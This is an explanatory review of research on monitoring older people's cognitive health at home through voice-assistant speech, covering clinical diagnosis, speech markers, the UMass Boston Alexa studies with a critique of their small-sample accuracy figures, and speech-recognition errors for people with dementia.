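# Monitoring cognitive health at home with voice assistants and conversational agents: evidence, accessibility, privacy and clinical use

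## What speech at home can reveal about memory and thinking

Home monitoring of cognitive health means watching for changes in an older person's memory, attention, language or planning without a clinic visit. Speech is one of the easier things to record. Many people already own a voice assistant, a device or app such as Amazon Alexa that carries out short spoken commands. Researchers have also built conversational agents, software that holds a spoken conversation over several turns by phone, speaker or screen. A computer can analyze recordings from either for signs of decline.

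Most of this work concerns dementia, a decline in memory or thinking severe enough to disrupt everyday life. According to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Dementia* (2026), 57 million people had dementia in 2021, and nearly 10 million more develop it each year. Alzheimer's disease, in which abnormal proteins build up in the brain and nerve cells die, is the most common cause and may contribute to 60–70% of cases.

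Researchers would like to detect cognitive decline earlier, at the stage of mild cognitive impairment (MCI), when a person has measurable decline beyond normal ageing but still manages daily life. The Alzheimer's Association estimates that about 20% of Americans aged 65 and over have MCI (*2026 Alzheimer's Disease Facts and Figures*). MCI has many causes and does not always lead to dementia. In a Norwegian population study that the Association draws on, only about a third of people aged 70 and over with MCI had biological signs of Alzheimer's disease.

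Altuna (2026) explains in *From cognitive screening to digital phenotyping* that daily function separates mild cognitive impairment (MCI) from dementia. If two people have equally poor memory, the one who still handles bills, medicines and shopping alone has MCI, and the one who no longer can has dementia. A voice recording holds little direct evidence of daily function, so no speech test can distinguish the two conditions by itself.

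### How doctors diagnose decline now, and why they often do it late

A doctor usually starts by asking what the patient and a relative have noticed and what has changed in daily life. A short test follows, often the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA), which takes ten to fifteen minutes and covers attention, planning, drawing, abstract thinking and the recall of words after a delay. The maximum score is 30, and many studies treat anything below 26 as impaired. Altuna warns that clinics need to calibrate the cut-off locally because schooling, culture and language affect scores on brief tests.

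The doctor also has to look for causes that treatment can reverse. Depression, untreated sleep apnoea, thyroid problems, vitamin deficiencies, heavy drinking and the side effects of medicines can all produce the symptoms of dementia.

Doctors need biological evidence from a brain scan, spinal fluid or, more recently, blood to show that Alzheimer's disease is causing a person's symptoms. The Alzheimer's Association reports that 15% to 30% of people who meet the symptom criteria for Alzheimer's dementia lack the biological signs of the disease. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared its first two blood tests for Alzheimer's in 2025. Specialists can use one to detect amyloid plaques, the protein clumps typical of the disease. The other is for ruling out Alzheimer's changes in primary care.

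Many people reach this process late. They first see a general practitioner about vague worries, low mood, bad sleep or a relative's concern, which doctors can easily misread. Brief tests can miss decline in highly educated people, and people with little schooling can fail them for reasons that go back to childhood. With only one score, a doctor also can't tell whether a result that is normal for the population is a steep drop for the patient. Delay can now rule out treatment too, because lecanemab and donanemab, the two drugs that slow Alzheimer's disease by clearing amyloid, are approved only for people with MCI or mild dementia.

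### What changes in a person's speech

Speaking draws on memory for words, attention, planning and control of the voice at once, so trouble in any of them may be audible. Asked about last night's dinner, one person might reply, "I had grilled salmon with potatoes, and then the apple tart my daughter brought on Sunday." Another might reply, "I had the … um … the fish, the pink one, with potatoes. And my daughter brought the … the thing, the sweet thing. We had fish."

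The second speaker remembers the meal but cannot find the words "salmon" and "tart", and says "the pink one" and "the sweet thing" instead. Linguistic features measure what a person says, including word choice, grammar, repetition and coherence. A simple one is the number of different words divided by the total. Without the "um", the second answer has 15 different words out of 23, or 0.65, while the first repeats no words and scores 1. Longer answers naturally repeat more words, so a fair comparison counts words within a window of fixed length. Acoustic features measure how the speech sounds, including pauses, rate, loudness, pitch and steadiness of voice. In the second answer, they would capture the two silences, each just before a noun the speaker could not find.

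The Alzheimer's Association counts occasional trouble finding a word as ordinary ageing, and contrasts it with calling a watch a "hand clock" or stopping in mid-conversation with no idea how to go on. One halting answer about dinner is therefore very weak evidence of cognitive decline.

Pauses have attracted particular attention. *Speech and sMRI as multimodal biomarkers for early detection of Alzheimer's disease*, a 2026 review, treats longer and more frequent silences as an early change, a sign that the speaker retrieves words more slowly. A drop in speaking rate comes later. *Early Detection of Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias From Spontaneous Speech* reports that AI models using audio generally outperformed those using written transcripts, but the two performed equally well once the researchers marked pauses in the transcripts. An automatic transcript that omits silences therefore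 probably loses some of the most useful information.

In *Towards a speech-based digital biomarker for cognitive impairment*, Heitz, Engler and Langer (2026) studied what speech can reveal about cognition in an unusually large sample of 1,003 native English speakers aged 60 or over, recruited online in Britain and the United States. Participants described two drawings into their computer's microphone and took a set of cognitive tests. The researchers then trained a model to predict the test scores from speech together with age, education and other background facts. The model accounted for 27% of the variation between people in language scores, 13% in executive function (the ability to plan and to switch between tasks), 5% in mental speed and 4% in memory.

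Background facts alone explained 7% of the variation in language scores, so speech added a good deal, though it probably helped that some of the language tests were spoken. Speech predicted memory poorly, which is a problem for a method aimed mainly at a disease best known for memory loss. Heitz and colleagues suspect the task was the cause, because describing a picture in front of you requires no recall, and they suggest asking people to retell a story instead. But their participants also talked about their past week, which does require memory, and the predictions were still poor.

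In the same study, whether a speaker came from Britain or the United States was among the strongest predictors of the language score. British participants did better on the tests, most likely because of who had signed up on the recruitment site. The model used this difference in its predictions, although it has nothing to do with cognitive decline.

Researchers still disagree over which speech trait matters most. Cassella (2026), in *Scientists Discover a Speech Trait That Can Foreshadow Cognitive Decline*, quotes the neuroscientist Adolfo García, who considers vocabulary the most important. García argues that people with mild Alzheimer's disease can sound fluent because their pronunciation and much of their grammar survive, while their words become fewer and vaguer. He also co-founded a speech-testing app, so he has a stake in the answer. Cassella contrasts his view with a 2024 study by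 Jed Meltzer and colleagues, which found that general talking speed was a better indicator than difficulty finding words. Baycrest's later *Everyday speech may reveal early signs* (2025) makes this contrast less clear, because it links pauses, fillers and word-finding trouble all to executive function.

### Listening in, or asking questions

Passive collection means analysing speech that people produce anyway. Active collection means giving people set questions or tasks and analysing their answers. For example, *Subtle changes in speech may help predict dementia risk* (Oman Observer, 2026) opens with a 76-year-old woman repeating "ga ba da" as fast as she can. Set tasks make answers comparable between people and between months, but people have to make time to do them. Passive collection takes no effort from the people recorded, but their speech is harder to compare because one recording may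 be a shopping list and the next an argument. Alexa commands, which one research team recorded in homes over 18 months, could be either type, depending on whether people make their own requests or work through a researcher's list.

In a Japanese experiment, Yamada, Shinkawa and colleagues (2021) tried to make active collection feel less like an examination. *Tablet-Based Automatic Assessment for Early Detection of Alzheimer's Disease Using Speech Responses* describes how 76 older people, 37 of them with MCI, answered eight questions about daily life on an iPad. The questions included what they had eaten for dinner on each of the last two days, how they had slept, what they would do in an earthquake, and which of two travel destinations they would choose, with three reasons. They also did five standard tasks, such as counting backwards and describing a picture. The software took 369 measurements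 of sound and timing from each answer but did not analyse the words.

A single question about daily life distinguished the two groups less well than a single standard task. On average, about 8 of the 369 measurements differed between the groups for each question, compared with 29 for each task. But a model using the answers to all eight questions classified almost as many people correctly (86.4%) as a model using the standard tasks (86.8%). The eight answers took a little over five minutes in total.

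Accuracy combines missed cases and false alarms, so researchers also report sensitivity, the share of impaired people a test flags, and specificity, the share of unimpaired people it does not flag. Using the daily-life questions, Yamada and colleagues reached a sensitivity of 85.9% and a specificity of 87.0%. In their sample, that means missing about five of the 37 people with MCI and wrongly flagging about five of the 39 without it.

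Such figures are meaningful only if the model is tested on people whose data it was not trained on. Yamada and colleagues split their data into ten parts, trained the model on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had been used for testing. Many small studies use leave-one-person-out testing, which trains on all participants but one, tests on that person, and repeats for each participant. Both methods guard against a model that has merely memorised its sample, but not against an unbalanced sample, and this one was somewhat unbalanced. The people with MCI were nearly four years older on average, and 24 of the 37 were men, compared with 17 of the 39 others. Age and sex both affect the sound of a voice, so these differences may explain part of the accuracy. The recordings were also made in a laboratory, without household noise such as a television or someone calling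 from another room.

About half of Yamada's participants had MCI, far more than in an ordinary neighbourhood. If the same test were given to 1,000 older people, 200 of whom had MCI, it would correctly flag about 172 of the 200 and wrongly flag about 104 of the other 800, so nearly four in ten alarms would be false. That share is much higher when impairment is rarer and the test is weaker. Psychiatric News' *Assessing cognitive status with acoustics* gives an estimate for software that analysed recorded clinic visits. If one patient in ten were impaired, only 16% of the patients it flagged would be impaired.

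### Other reasons for the same signs

A long pause before a noun has many possible causes. Depression and anxiety lower people's performance on cognitive tests, and poor sleep impairs attention and memory. A sedating medicine can slow a person's answers. Someone with hearing loss may hear only part of a question, hesitate, and answer a different one. A person speaking a second language often searches for words without any cognitive decline. Other illnesses change the voice directly. HealthDay's *Voice changes might be a warning sign of impending brain decline* reports that 75% to 90% of people with Parkinson's disease develop impaired voice quality and slurred speech. Altuna adds accent, dialect, a poor microphone and background noise to the list of possible confounders.

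Studies often exclude people whose depression or language background could affect the results. Yamada and colleagues excluded anyone with major depression or a poor command of Japanese, and Heitz and colleagues included only native English speakers. This is reasonable in early research, where a mixed sample would hide a weak signal, but it means readers can't assume the published accuracy applies to people with depression or those who learned English as adults.

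### Three different jobs

Claims about speech monitoring tend to run together three uses that need different evidence.

Detecting impairment on a single occasion, as a screening test does, means comparing a person with other people. Both the Japanese experiment and the large online study did this. Differences between people in accent, schooling and natural speaking speed make the comparison less reliable.

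Tracking change means comparing a person with their own past. A lifelong accent matters less in this comparison because it is present in earlier recordings too, but a new sleeping pill or worsening hearing still matters a great deal. This is the strongest use for home devices because they can record often, and Altuna points out that repeated measurement averages out the effects of a bad night or a stressful morning. The Baycrest Foundation's *How Speech and Cognitive Decline Are Connected* explains that people improve with practice when they repeat ordinary memory tests, which can hide real decline. Everyday talk may be less affected by practice. People also seem willing to take part. *The collection of speech data for the assessment of cognition remotely* describes a tablet study lasting several days in which more than 90% of participants kept to the schedule, though all of them were cognitively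 unimpaired. Tracking requires proof that a score stays stable when the person has not changed and moves when they have. A model can separate two groups of people very well and still fail at this, and Heitz and colleagues, who recorded each participant only once, say their data cannot settle the question.

Speech can support a diagnosis by giving a doctor evidence to weigh alongside the history, tests and biological evidence, but it cannot identify the cause. The same halting answer may come from Alzheimer's disease, damaged blood vessels, depression or a bad week, and Altuna holds that digital tools should never assign a cause on their own. A record of pauses lengthening over a year could still give a doctor good reason to order a blood test sooner, or to ask a daughter whether her father has begun to mix up his pills.

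## Alexa commands recorded in the home for 18 months

In September 2019, the US National Institute on Aging began funding an attempt to detect cognitive decline from the commands older people give a voice assistant. The four-year grant was $1,179,714, according to UMass Boston's *Hey, Google?* (2020). Xiaohui Liang, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Boston, led the project with the geriatrician John Batsis, who later moved from Dartmouth to the University of North Carolina.

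The researchers planned to collect recordings passively. People living alone would use Alexa as they pleased, and software would search the recordings for signs of change. In the project summary published by the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, they proposed a model that compares one person's speech at two dates, which would cancel out most of the traits particular to that person's voice. They also planned to count how often people repeated themselves. They allowed 18 months for laboratory work and 28 months for recording in homes.

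### Reading commands from a list

The group began with a task easier to control. Liang, Batsis and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating voice-assistant commands for dementia detection*, asked 40 people aged 65 or over to read 30 Alexa commands in a fixed order. The list ran from "Alexa, what time is it?" to a command to call a ten-digit phone number. Because of the pandemic, participants spoke over Zoom, and a laptop in the researchers' office played their voices to an Alexa device beside it. The researchers classed the 22 people who scored below 26 on the MoCA as having MCI and the other 18 as healthy.

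Liang and colleagues took 163 measurements per person from Alexa's recordings and transcripts, such as how many attempts a command needed and how long it lasted. The best models using all 163 classified 27 of the 40 participants (68%) correctly. Classifying everyone as impaired would have been correct for 55%. Some models reached 80% to 90% after the researchers tried different combinations of measurements, but the researchers warn that these models may be overfitted, meaning that they rely on chance patterns in this sample that would not recur in another.

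People had particular trouble with the phone number. If they paused too long between digits, Alexa stopped recording and returned an error. A long pause therefore appears in the data as a failed command, with no record of its length. Partly for this reason, Liang and colleagues left pauses out of their analysis, although pauses are among the more promising signs in ordinary speech.

Extra attempts did not always indicate poorer cognition either. One participant with a perfect MoCA score of 30 produced far more commands than anyone else on an item about a daughter's birthday. When Alexa asked the participant to confirm that it should note "my daughter's birthday", the participant answered, "not your daughter but my daughter".

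The larger 2023 study *Early Detection of Cognitive Decline Using Voice Assistant Commands*, by Kurtz, Zhu and colleagues, recruited 30 healthy people, 30 with MCI and 30 with diagnosed dementia, one of whom could not produce any commands. Its models separated dementia from healthy ageing with about 97% accuracy, but this was an easy contrast because the dementia group had an average MoCA score of about 14, against 27 in the healthy group. Sixteen of the 30 people with dementia were 80 or older, and none of the healthy participants were.

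The models mostly failed to separate MCI from healthy ageing, which is the harder and more useful task. The best of 35 combinations of model and measurements reached 62.8%, and the average was about 48%, slightly worse than chance. Kurtz and colleagues point out that most people in both groups could read the 30 commands correctly, so the transcripts hardly differed and only the sound of the voice was left to analyse.

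So the best figure for detecting MCI fell from 90% with 40 people to 62.8% with 60. The two studies did not use identical measurements, but a drop like this is common when researchers pick the highest of many results from a small sample and then repeat the test with more people. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) uses the same recordings to study speech recognition errors.

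### Seven sessions, three months apart

For the next stage, the group recruited 35 people and met them by video call every three months between 2022 and 2024. In each of the seven sessions, Alexa asked 18 questions from telephone memory tests, such as naming as many animals as possible in a minute or counting backwards from 20. The participants also took the MoCA each time.

In *Analyzing Multimodal Features of Spontaneous Voice Assistant Commands for Mild Cognitive Impairment*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2024) describe a task in which the same 35 people received only an intent, such as playing music, and had to word a suitable command themselves. Wording a command takes more thought than reading a sentence aloud, and the task separated the two groups somewhat better.

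*Exploiting Longitudinal Speech Sessions via Voice Assistant Systems for Early Detection* (Qi, Shi and colleagues, 2024) analysed the answers given to the 18 questions in 243 sessions to test whether a person's earlier sessions help a model judge the current one. It reported F1 scores, which combine sensitivity with precision (the share of flagged people who are impaired). Models using one session at a time averaged an F1 of 58.6% with acoustic features and 62.1% with linguistic features. Adding all of the person's earlier sessions raised the averages to 71.2% and 75.1%.

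The way the researchers tested their models may have inflated the improvement, so this may be weaker evidence for repeated measurement than it looks. They split the 243 sessions into ten parts for training and testing, but do not say whether they kept all of one person's sessions in the same part. If they did not, a woman's first five sessions could be in the training data while her first six, including the same five, were in the test data. A model could then do well by matching her voice to her label from the training data. Adding earlier sessions increases this overlap, so the new method would have benefited from it more than the old one.

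Qi and colleagues also tried to predict change directly, as the original grant had proposed. They formed 1,448 pairs of sessions, each pair from one person, and labelled a pair as a decline or an improvement if the MoCA score had crossed the cut-off of 26. The best average accuracy was 76.2%. They do not report how many pairs fell into each class, but they list "limited cognitive changes" among the study's weaknesses. If three-quarters of the pairs showed no change, a model that always predicted "no change" would have been almost as accurate. The labels are also crude, because a fall from 26 to 25 counts as a decline but a fall from 25 to 19 does not.

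### The home recordings

Fifteen of the 35 participants, seven women and eight men with an average age of 74, also agreed to let the researchers collect their everyday Alexa commands for 18 months. *Cog-TiPRO* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The researchers labelled the eight people who scored below 26 on their first MoCA as having MCI and the seven who scored 26 or above as healthy. They do not explain why the other 20 participants contributed only the quarterly sessions. The group had also surveyed older users about privacy, according to UNC School of Medicine's *Smart and Connected Health*.

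Each person gave about 47 commands a week. At that rate, the 15 of them would have given roughly 55,000 over the whole period. Nobody told them what to ask for. *Exploiting Longitudinal Speech Data via Voice Assistant Systems for Early Detection*, a conference poster by Qi, Zhu and colleagues, lists the most common kinds of command among its older users: audio (25.6%), "play" (20.2%), connected home devices (12.6%), weather (8.3%) and calendar (6.7%).

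To clean the data, the researchers removed background noise from the audio and deleted "Alexa" and other wake words from the transcripts. They also removed empty commands and those Alexa had marked as not understood. Excluding the latter may have discarded useful information, since in the 2022 study the MCI group produced 63 unrecognised commands and the healthy group only 11.

Next, a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, reads a month of one person's transcripts and summarizes how that person used language and the device. Its prompt contains background on how MCI affects speech, instructions on what to look for, and sample commands from both groups. Another program, Sentence-BERT, converts the summary into 384 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.

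The researchers did not write the final prompt themselves. They set up a loop in which the language model improved it:

1. The language model extracts features from a small batch of transcripts, using the current prompt.
2. It uses those features to guess whether each person has MCI.
3. The program compares the guesses with the labels and collects the mistakes.
4. The language model examines the mistakes and suggests edits to the prompt.

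The loop ran three times on a batch of 64 items, 51 for training and 13 for validation. The researchers kept the prompt with the highest F1 score on the validation items. With so few items, a single different prediction can change which prompt scores highest.

A separate program, HuBERT, trained on a large collection of recorded speech, converts the sound of the voice in each month's audio into 768 numbers. Together these numbers reflect pitch, rhythm and articulation, but no single number corresponds to a trait that a doctor could name.

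The researchers then joined the two sets, giving 1,152 numbers per person per month, or 20,736 over 18 months. iTransformer, a model designed for time-series data, takes in the monthly sequence and classifies the person as having MCI or being healthy. For comparison, they repeated everything with another time-series model, PatchTST. They used leave-one-person-out testing and averaged the results of five runs with different random starting points.

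### What 73.8% means with 15 people

The best version used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as its language model and was 73.8% accurate. Qi and colleagues then removed one component at a time to see how much each contributed. The last column converts their accuracy figures into numbers of people.

| Version | Accuracy | F1 score | Correct out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 73.80% | 72.67% | 11.1 |
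| Without prompt refinement | 46.67% | 43.33% | 7.0 |
| Without the monthly sequence model | 60.00% | 62.92% | 9.0 |
| Without sound features | 64.39% | 69.06% | 9.7 |

The abstract reports an improvement of 27.13% over the baseline. This is the difference, in percentage points, between the complete system and the version without prompt refinement. That version is a very weak baseline because it classified only seven of the 15 people correctly, while labeling everyone as impaired would have gotten eight right, or 53%. HuBERT's sound features are a better comparison. Used in the same sequence model without a language model, they classified ten people correctly, or 66.67%, so the prompts and summaries added about one correct classification.

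A sample of 15 also leaves a wide margin of error. The Wilson formula, a standard way to put a range around a proportion from a small sample, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share correct (11/15), n is the number of people (15), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 48% to 89%, so the true accuracy in similar people could plausibly be excellent, or it could be lower than the 53% achievable without using the recordings. Narrowing the interval to about five points either side would require around 300 participants.

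The F1 score is no more reassuring. The complete system scored 72.67%, while calling everyone impaired would identify all eight people with MCI at a precision of 8/15, giving an F1 of 69.6% for the impaired group. Qi and colleagues do not report sensitivity or specificity, so readers can't tell whether the system tended to miss people with MCI or wrongly flag people without it.

The figure of 73.80% is also odd, because five runs over 15 people produce 75 classifications, and no whole number of correct ones out of 75 gives 73.80%. Perhaps the model classified each person more than once, for example after successive months. That would be reasonable, but it would not make the sample larger, because repeated classifications of one person, all checked against the same label, are not independent tests.

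### Picking the best of 34

The 73.8% is the highest of the 34 accuracies in the table. Qi and colleagues tested 17 kinds of input with both sequence models, and 13 of the 34 combinations did no better than calling everyone impaired. Guessing by coin toss whether each of 15 people is impaired gets 11 or more right about 6% of the time, so 34 sets of guesses would produce about two such scores on average, and the table contains one. This comparison is rough because the published figures are averages of five runs, but it shows that a single high score is weak evidence here.

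Most of the 34 were baselines, so it would be unfair to count them all as attempts at the top score. Six were versions of the complete system, using three language models and two sequence models. They scored between 62% and 73.8%, with an average of about 68%, or ten people out of 15. All six beat 53%, which is mildly encouraging, but they were tested on the same 15 people, so chance could easily have raised all their scores together. The average is still a better estimate of the method's performance than the maximum.

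A more serious problem may lie in the prompt refinement. Leave-one-person-out testing works only if no part of the system has learned from the data of the person left out. Qi and colleagues use this method in their evaluation, but they do not report rerunning the refinement loop 15 times, each time without the person being tested. They describe the loop as running on a batch of monthly transcripts, of which 15 people over 18 months yield at most 270. If they drew 64 at random from all participants' transcripts, any given person had a better than 99% chance of being in the batch.

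In that case, the language model had already been given some of the test person's commands, been corrected on some of its mistakes and adjusted the prompt accordingly. The paper doesn't prove that this happened. But removing prompt refinement hurt accuracy more than removing any other component, so this is the worst place for such a leak. The group could check for it easily, because it already has the data and only needs to repeat the refinement loop with each test person properly excluded.

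### Labels, volunteers and old models

Even a perfect score would show only that the system agrees with one short test. Kurtz and colleagues acknowledge that the MoCA does not diagnose MCI. Some participants in their 2023 study had dementia with a MoCA score of 23, and others had MCI with a score as low as 17.

Many people in the later group also scored close to the cutoff. *Task-Centric Multimodal Learning for Cognitive Impairment Detection* (Vaish, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports average MoCA scores for seven participants from the 35-person project, and four of those averages are within one point of the cutoff of 26. A bad night could change such a person's label from "healthy" in March to "impaired" in June. In a sample of 15, one changed label moves the accuracy by almost seven percentage points.

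Qi and colleagues also give each participant a single label, from the first assessment, although they describe their model as predicting a person's status in the following month. The model therefore learned to separate people who already differed at the start of the study. This did not require detecting whether anyone got worse, even though the paper's title includes the phrase "detect cognitive decline". In the terms of the previous section, this is detection on a single occasion, using 18 months of data.

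The participants were unusually good with technology. They averaged more than 4.5 out of 5 on a questionnaire about using mobile devices, and ten had used a voice assistant before. A research assistant trained them to set up the device, monitored how much they used it and emailed them when their use dropped sharply. This support makes sense for collecting a complete dataset, but a person who stops using Alexa may be losing the ability to use it, and the emails could hide that. A commercial service without a research assistant would probably collect less data, with longer gaps.

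Qi and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1-mini, and small models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2 families, all of which newer models have long since overtaken. A current model would very likely write better summaries of a month's commands, but it might not raise the accuracy. GPT-4.1-mini, the newest of the three models tested in the complete system, scored 71.33%, slightly below GPT-4o-mini. The difference amounts to less than one person, so it doesn't show which model is better. A stronger language model can't make up for having only 15 people to learn from.

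### Three identical requests in half a minute

Using the language model's summaries, Qi and colleagues describe how the commands of people with MCI differed from those of healthy participants in the home study. People with MCI sometimes made the same request three or more times within 30 seconds, or asked again for information that Alexa had just given. They started to correct themselves and then went back to the original, as in "wake me at 7... uh 8... no, 7", or gave up with "never mind". Some of their daily logs contained only commands for alarms, lights and volume. The healthy participants varied their wording more, asked more exploratory questions and followed up on the answers.

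A doctor or family member can understand "he asked for the same thing three times in half a minute" far more easily than the 768 numbers from HuBERT. Repetition also has a plausible link to memory. Liang and colleagues had proposed studying repetition at home because people with dementia may lose track of time and forget that they have already asked.

But Qi and colleagues give no counts, so readers can't tell whether the bursts of identical requests came from most of the eight people with MCI or only one, or how often the healthy participants did the same. Anyone might repeat a command if the device mishears it, the Wi-Fi drops out or the music is too loud. The researchers also describe no step for removing commands spoken by family members or visitors, so some of the repetition may not be the participants' own.

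The list is partly circular too. Qi and colleagues point out that the habits match known signs of cognitive decline, but they had described some of those signs in the prompt, including hesitation and changes in vocabulary and grammar, and had included examples from each group. A language model asked to find such signs in a few hundred short commands will usually find some. For a stronger test, the researchers could choose a few simple counts in advance, such as identical requests within 30 seconds per 100 commands, and use ordinary software to compare them between new groups of people.

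### Should anyone rely on commands alone?

The case for purely passive collection is mainly that it takes little effort from participants and observes them often. Each participant in the home study produced around 200 commands a month without sitting a test, whereas the MoCA was given once a quarter. With that many observations, one bad evening has less effect on the results, and there is no test for people to get better at through practice.

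Commands may also show a little of how a person manages daily life, which a picture description can't. Someone who stops setting an oven timer after always using one, or who starts asking for the date every hour, has changed in a way that could affect their ability to live alone. The home study compared the commands only with MoCA labels, not with any measure of daily function, so it did not test this idea.

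However, commands are poor samples of speech. Most are a few words long, and nearly half of those in the group's breakdown involved audio or playing something. Liang and colleagues observed that most users, especially older adults, rely on a very small set of commands. A person saying "Alexa, stop" has little chance to search for a word or lose track of a sentence. If a long pause does occur, the device may cut it off.

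Cohn, Weakley and Lanzi (2025), in *Speech rate as a biomarker of cognitive impairment in technology‐directed tasks*, cite their own earlier finding that people speak more slowly to a device than to a person. A threshold for slow speech based on conversations with a doctor could therefore flag healthy people who are speaking carefully to Alexa.

When commands are tracked over months or years, changes in the device can be mistaken for changes in the person. Liang and colleagues had no access to Alexa's speech recogniser and noted that Amazon could update it at any time. Suppose an update in the ninth month makes the device worse at understanding one woman's accent. She starts repeating herself, and her record now looks like that of someone whose memory is failing. Comparing her with her own past would not correct this, because her earlier commands went through a different version of the recogniser.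 Researchers would need to know when updates happened, or keep the original audio and run all of it through one fixed recogniser.

On present evidence, passive commands alone are not a sound basis for telling anyone that they may have MCI. They might still be useful for prompting a proper check. Liang and colleagues proposed roughly this in 2022, with a system that would suggest seeing a clinician after it had repeatedly classified a previously healthy person as impaired. Even this use requires a known rate of false alarms over months, which can't be established from a study of 15 people.

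The group has partly returned to set tasks. In the home study, Qi and colleagues wrote that future work would include tasks designed to bring out known signs of decline. The group's newest paper, by Vaish and colleagues, uses recordings in which 35 people read commands, made up their own and answered Alexa's questions, and it adds video of their faces. Combining face, voice and words gave an accuracy of 76% both for reading commands and for answering questions. Voice alone was most accurate on the questions, at 67%. An interviewer was present at these sessions, which makes them very different from everyday use of Alexa at home.

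One could also combine the approaches by having the device ask one memory question a week and otherwise leaving people alone. The weekly answers would be comparable from month to month, and the everyday commands would show whether habits had changed. The idea in the original grant, that people whose cognition worsens over two or three years start to use Alexa differently, would still need its own test. Few participants changed much in 18 months, so that test will need more people and a longer study.

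## When the device misunderstands people with dementia

A voice assistant has to transcribe speech before it can carry out a command, and most software that analyses a person's words also needs a transcript. If the transcription is poor for people with dementia, the device frustrates them and the data about them becomes unreliable. Researchers measured this problem in *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, a 2026 paper for the human–computer interaction conference CHI.

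They took recordings from the UMass Boston project described in the previous section, in which older people read 30 Alexa commands over Zoom, and ran them through Whisper, an OpenAI speech recogniser. The analysis covered 30 unimpaired people, 28 with MCI and 25 with dementia. The people with dementia had a clinical diagnosis, while MoCA scores separated the other two groups.

### How many words come out wrong

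Word error rate compares an automatic transcript with what the person actually said:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken

One of the commands, "Alexa, turn the bedroom light red", has six words. If Whisper transcribes it as "Alexa, turn the bedroom right", one word is wrong and one is missing, so the word error rate is 2/6, or 0.33. The rate does not show which errors matter. Replacing "the" with "a" gives a rate of 1/6, or 0.17, and the command would probably still work. Replacing "on" with "off" in another six-word command gives the same rate, but the lamp would do the opposite of what the person wanted.

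Whisper's average word error rate was about 0.12 for unimpaired people, 0.14 for people with MCI and 0.32 for people with dementia. That is about one error for every eight words spoken by unimpaired people and almost one for every three spoken by people with dementia.

The people with dementia were about seven years older than the unimpaired group, and fewer of them had used a voice assistant. The researchers allowed for age, gender, race, education and experience with voice assistants in a statistical model, which left a gap of 0.14, or 14 extra errors per 100 words. The gap varied a good deal with the type of command and the version of Whisper. Adding the model's published coefficients to the average of 0.14 gives these approximate figures:

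| Condition | Extra errors per 100 words in dementia, compared with unimpaired people |
|---|---|
| Device commands (lights, music, volume) | 25 |
| Questions | 12 |
| Reminders, timers and lists | 5 |
| Whisper small | 22 |
| Whisper medium | 6 |

The gap was widest for device commands, which could be especially useful to someone who has trouble getting up to reach a switch. Part of the gap may arise because several of these commands are very short, so one wrong word in "Alexa, volume 8" gives a word error rate of 0.33.

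The medium version of Whisper has about three times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) as the small one, and it removed nearly three-quarters of the gap. Both versions run on an ordinary laptop, which the researchers wanted so that health recordings would not have to leave the computer. The study did not test larger or newer recognisers, which would probably narrow the gap further. It also did not test Amazon's recogniser, so these are not error rates for Alexa.

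However, the study tested Whisper under easy conditions. The researchers left out four people with MoCA scores below 10, remarks that were not part of the task, and the troublesome command with the phone number. They also excluded two people with dementia who had so much trouble saying the wake word that few of their commands registered. The remaining participants read aloud, and Whisper transcribes read speech more accurately than spontaneous speech. The researchers consider their figures a conservative estimate of the difficulty people would have at home.

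### Quiet voices and missing pauses

People with dementia spoke more slowly, more quietly and at a lower pitch than unimpaired participants. Their voices also had more shimmer, which is variation in loudness from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next. Quiet speech and shimmer were both associated with more transcription errors, but slow speech was associated with more errors only in the small version of Whisper.

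A change of one standard deviation in loudness or shimmer moved the error rate by only about 0.01, so these two features probably explain a small part of the gap between the groups. Loudness is also hard to compare over Zoom because video-call software can adjust the volume automatically.

The result for pauses went against expectation. Other studies have linked cognitive decline to more silence, but here silence took up a smaller share of the recordings in the dementia group, by about eight percentage points. Commands with less silence also had more errors. (One sentence in the paper's discussion reverses this second finding, but the results section and the table of coefficients agree.)

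The researchers suggest that the wake word may be responsible. People normally pause after saying "Alexa", and those with dementia may have gone straight into the command. This has not yet been tested. If it is correct, a detector trained on picture descriptions could give wrong results on voice commands, because more silence suggests decline when someone describes a picture, but a short pause after the wake word may be a sign that they are coping well.

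### Is there a gap for MCI?

The study found no reliable difference between people with MCI and unimpaired people (p = 0.87). An earlier analysis of the same kind of commands, which the study cites, reported rates of 0.22 for unimpaired people and 0.27 for people with MCI.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The earlier team reported plain averages and did not test whether a few unusual speakers produced the difference. The newer estimate is also imprecise. Given its standard error, the true rate in people with MCI could plausibly be anything from 0.04 lower to 0.05 higher than in unimpaired people, which just about includes the earlier gap of 0.05. Both earlier rates are also far higher than the new ones, perhaps because the earlier team used a weaker recogniser or kept the phone number in.

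So a small gap could still exist in MCI, but it would help little in identifying individuals. This fits Kurtz and colleagues' difficulty in separating the same two groups. Spontaneous requests might show a larger difference, since people would have to find their own words.

### An error can help the detector and defeat the user

In earlier work cited in the CHI paper, dementia detectors performed better with error-filled automatic transcripts than with perfect ones. The errors are informative because a recogniser makes more of them when a voice is quiet or unclear. A transcript can therefore improve a detector's accuracy even when it is too garbled for the assistant to carry out a request, such as turning on a light.

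A company that sells both the assistant and the monitoring would have a conflict of interest, because every improvement for the user could weaken the detector. It could avoid this by using the best recogniser for commands and a second, unchanging one for monitoring, though it would have to run the audio through both.

Speech recognisers also make more errors with African American English than with the speech of white Americans, and they do worse with many regional and foreign accents. Only seven of the 83 participants were Black, and five of those seven were in the dementia group. The analysis accounted for race, but a detector trained on raw errors from such a sample could learn to treat a dialect as a sign of dementia.

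People who give up on the device disappear from the data, which can make a detector seem to catch more cases of decline than it does. Suppose that 100 people receive a voice assistant and 20 of them are declining. Within a year, 10 of those 20 stop using it, as do eight of the other 80. A detector that flags 80% of the declining people who remain finds eight out of 10, but only 40% of the 20 who started.

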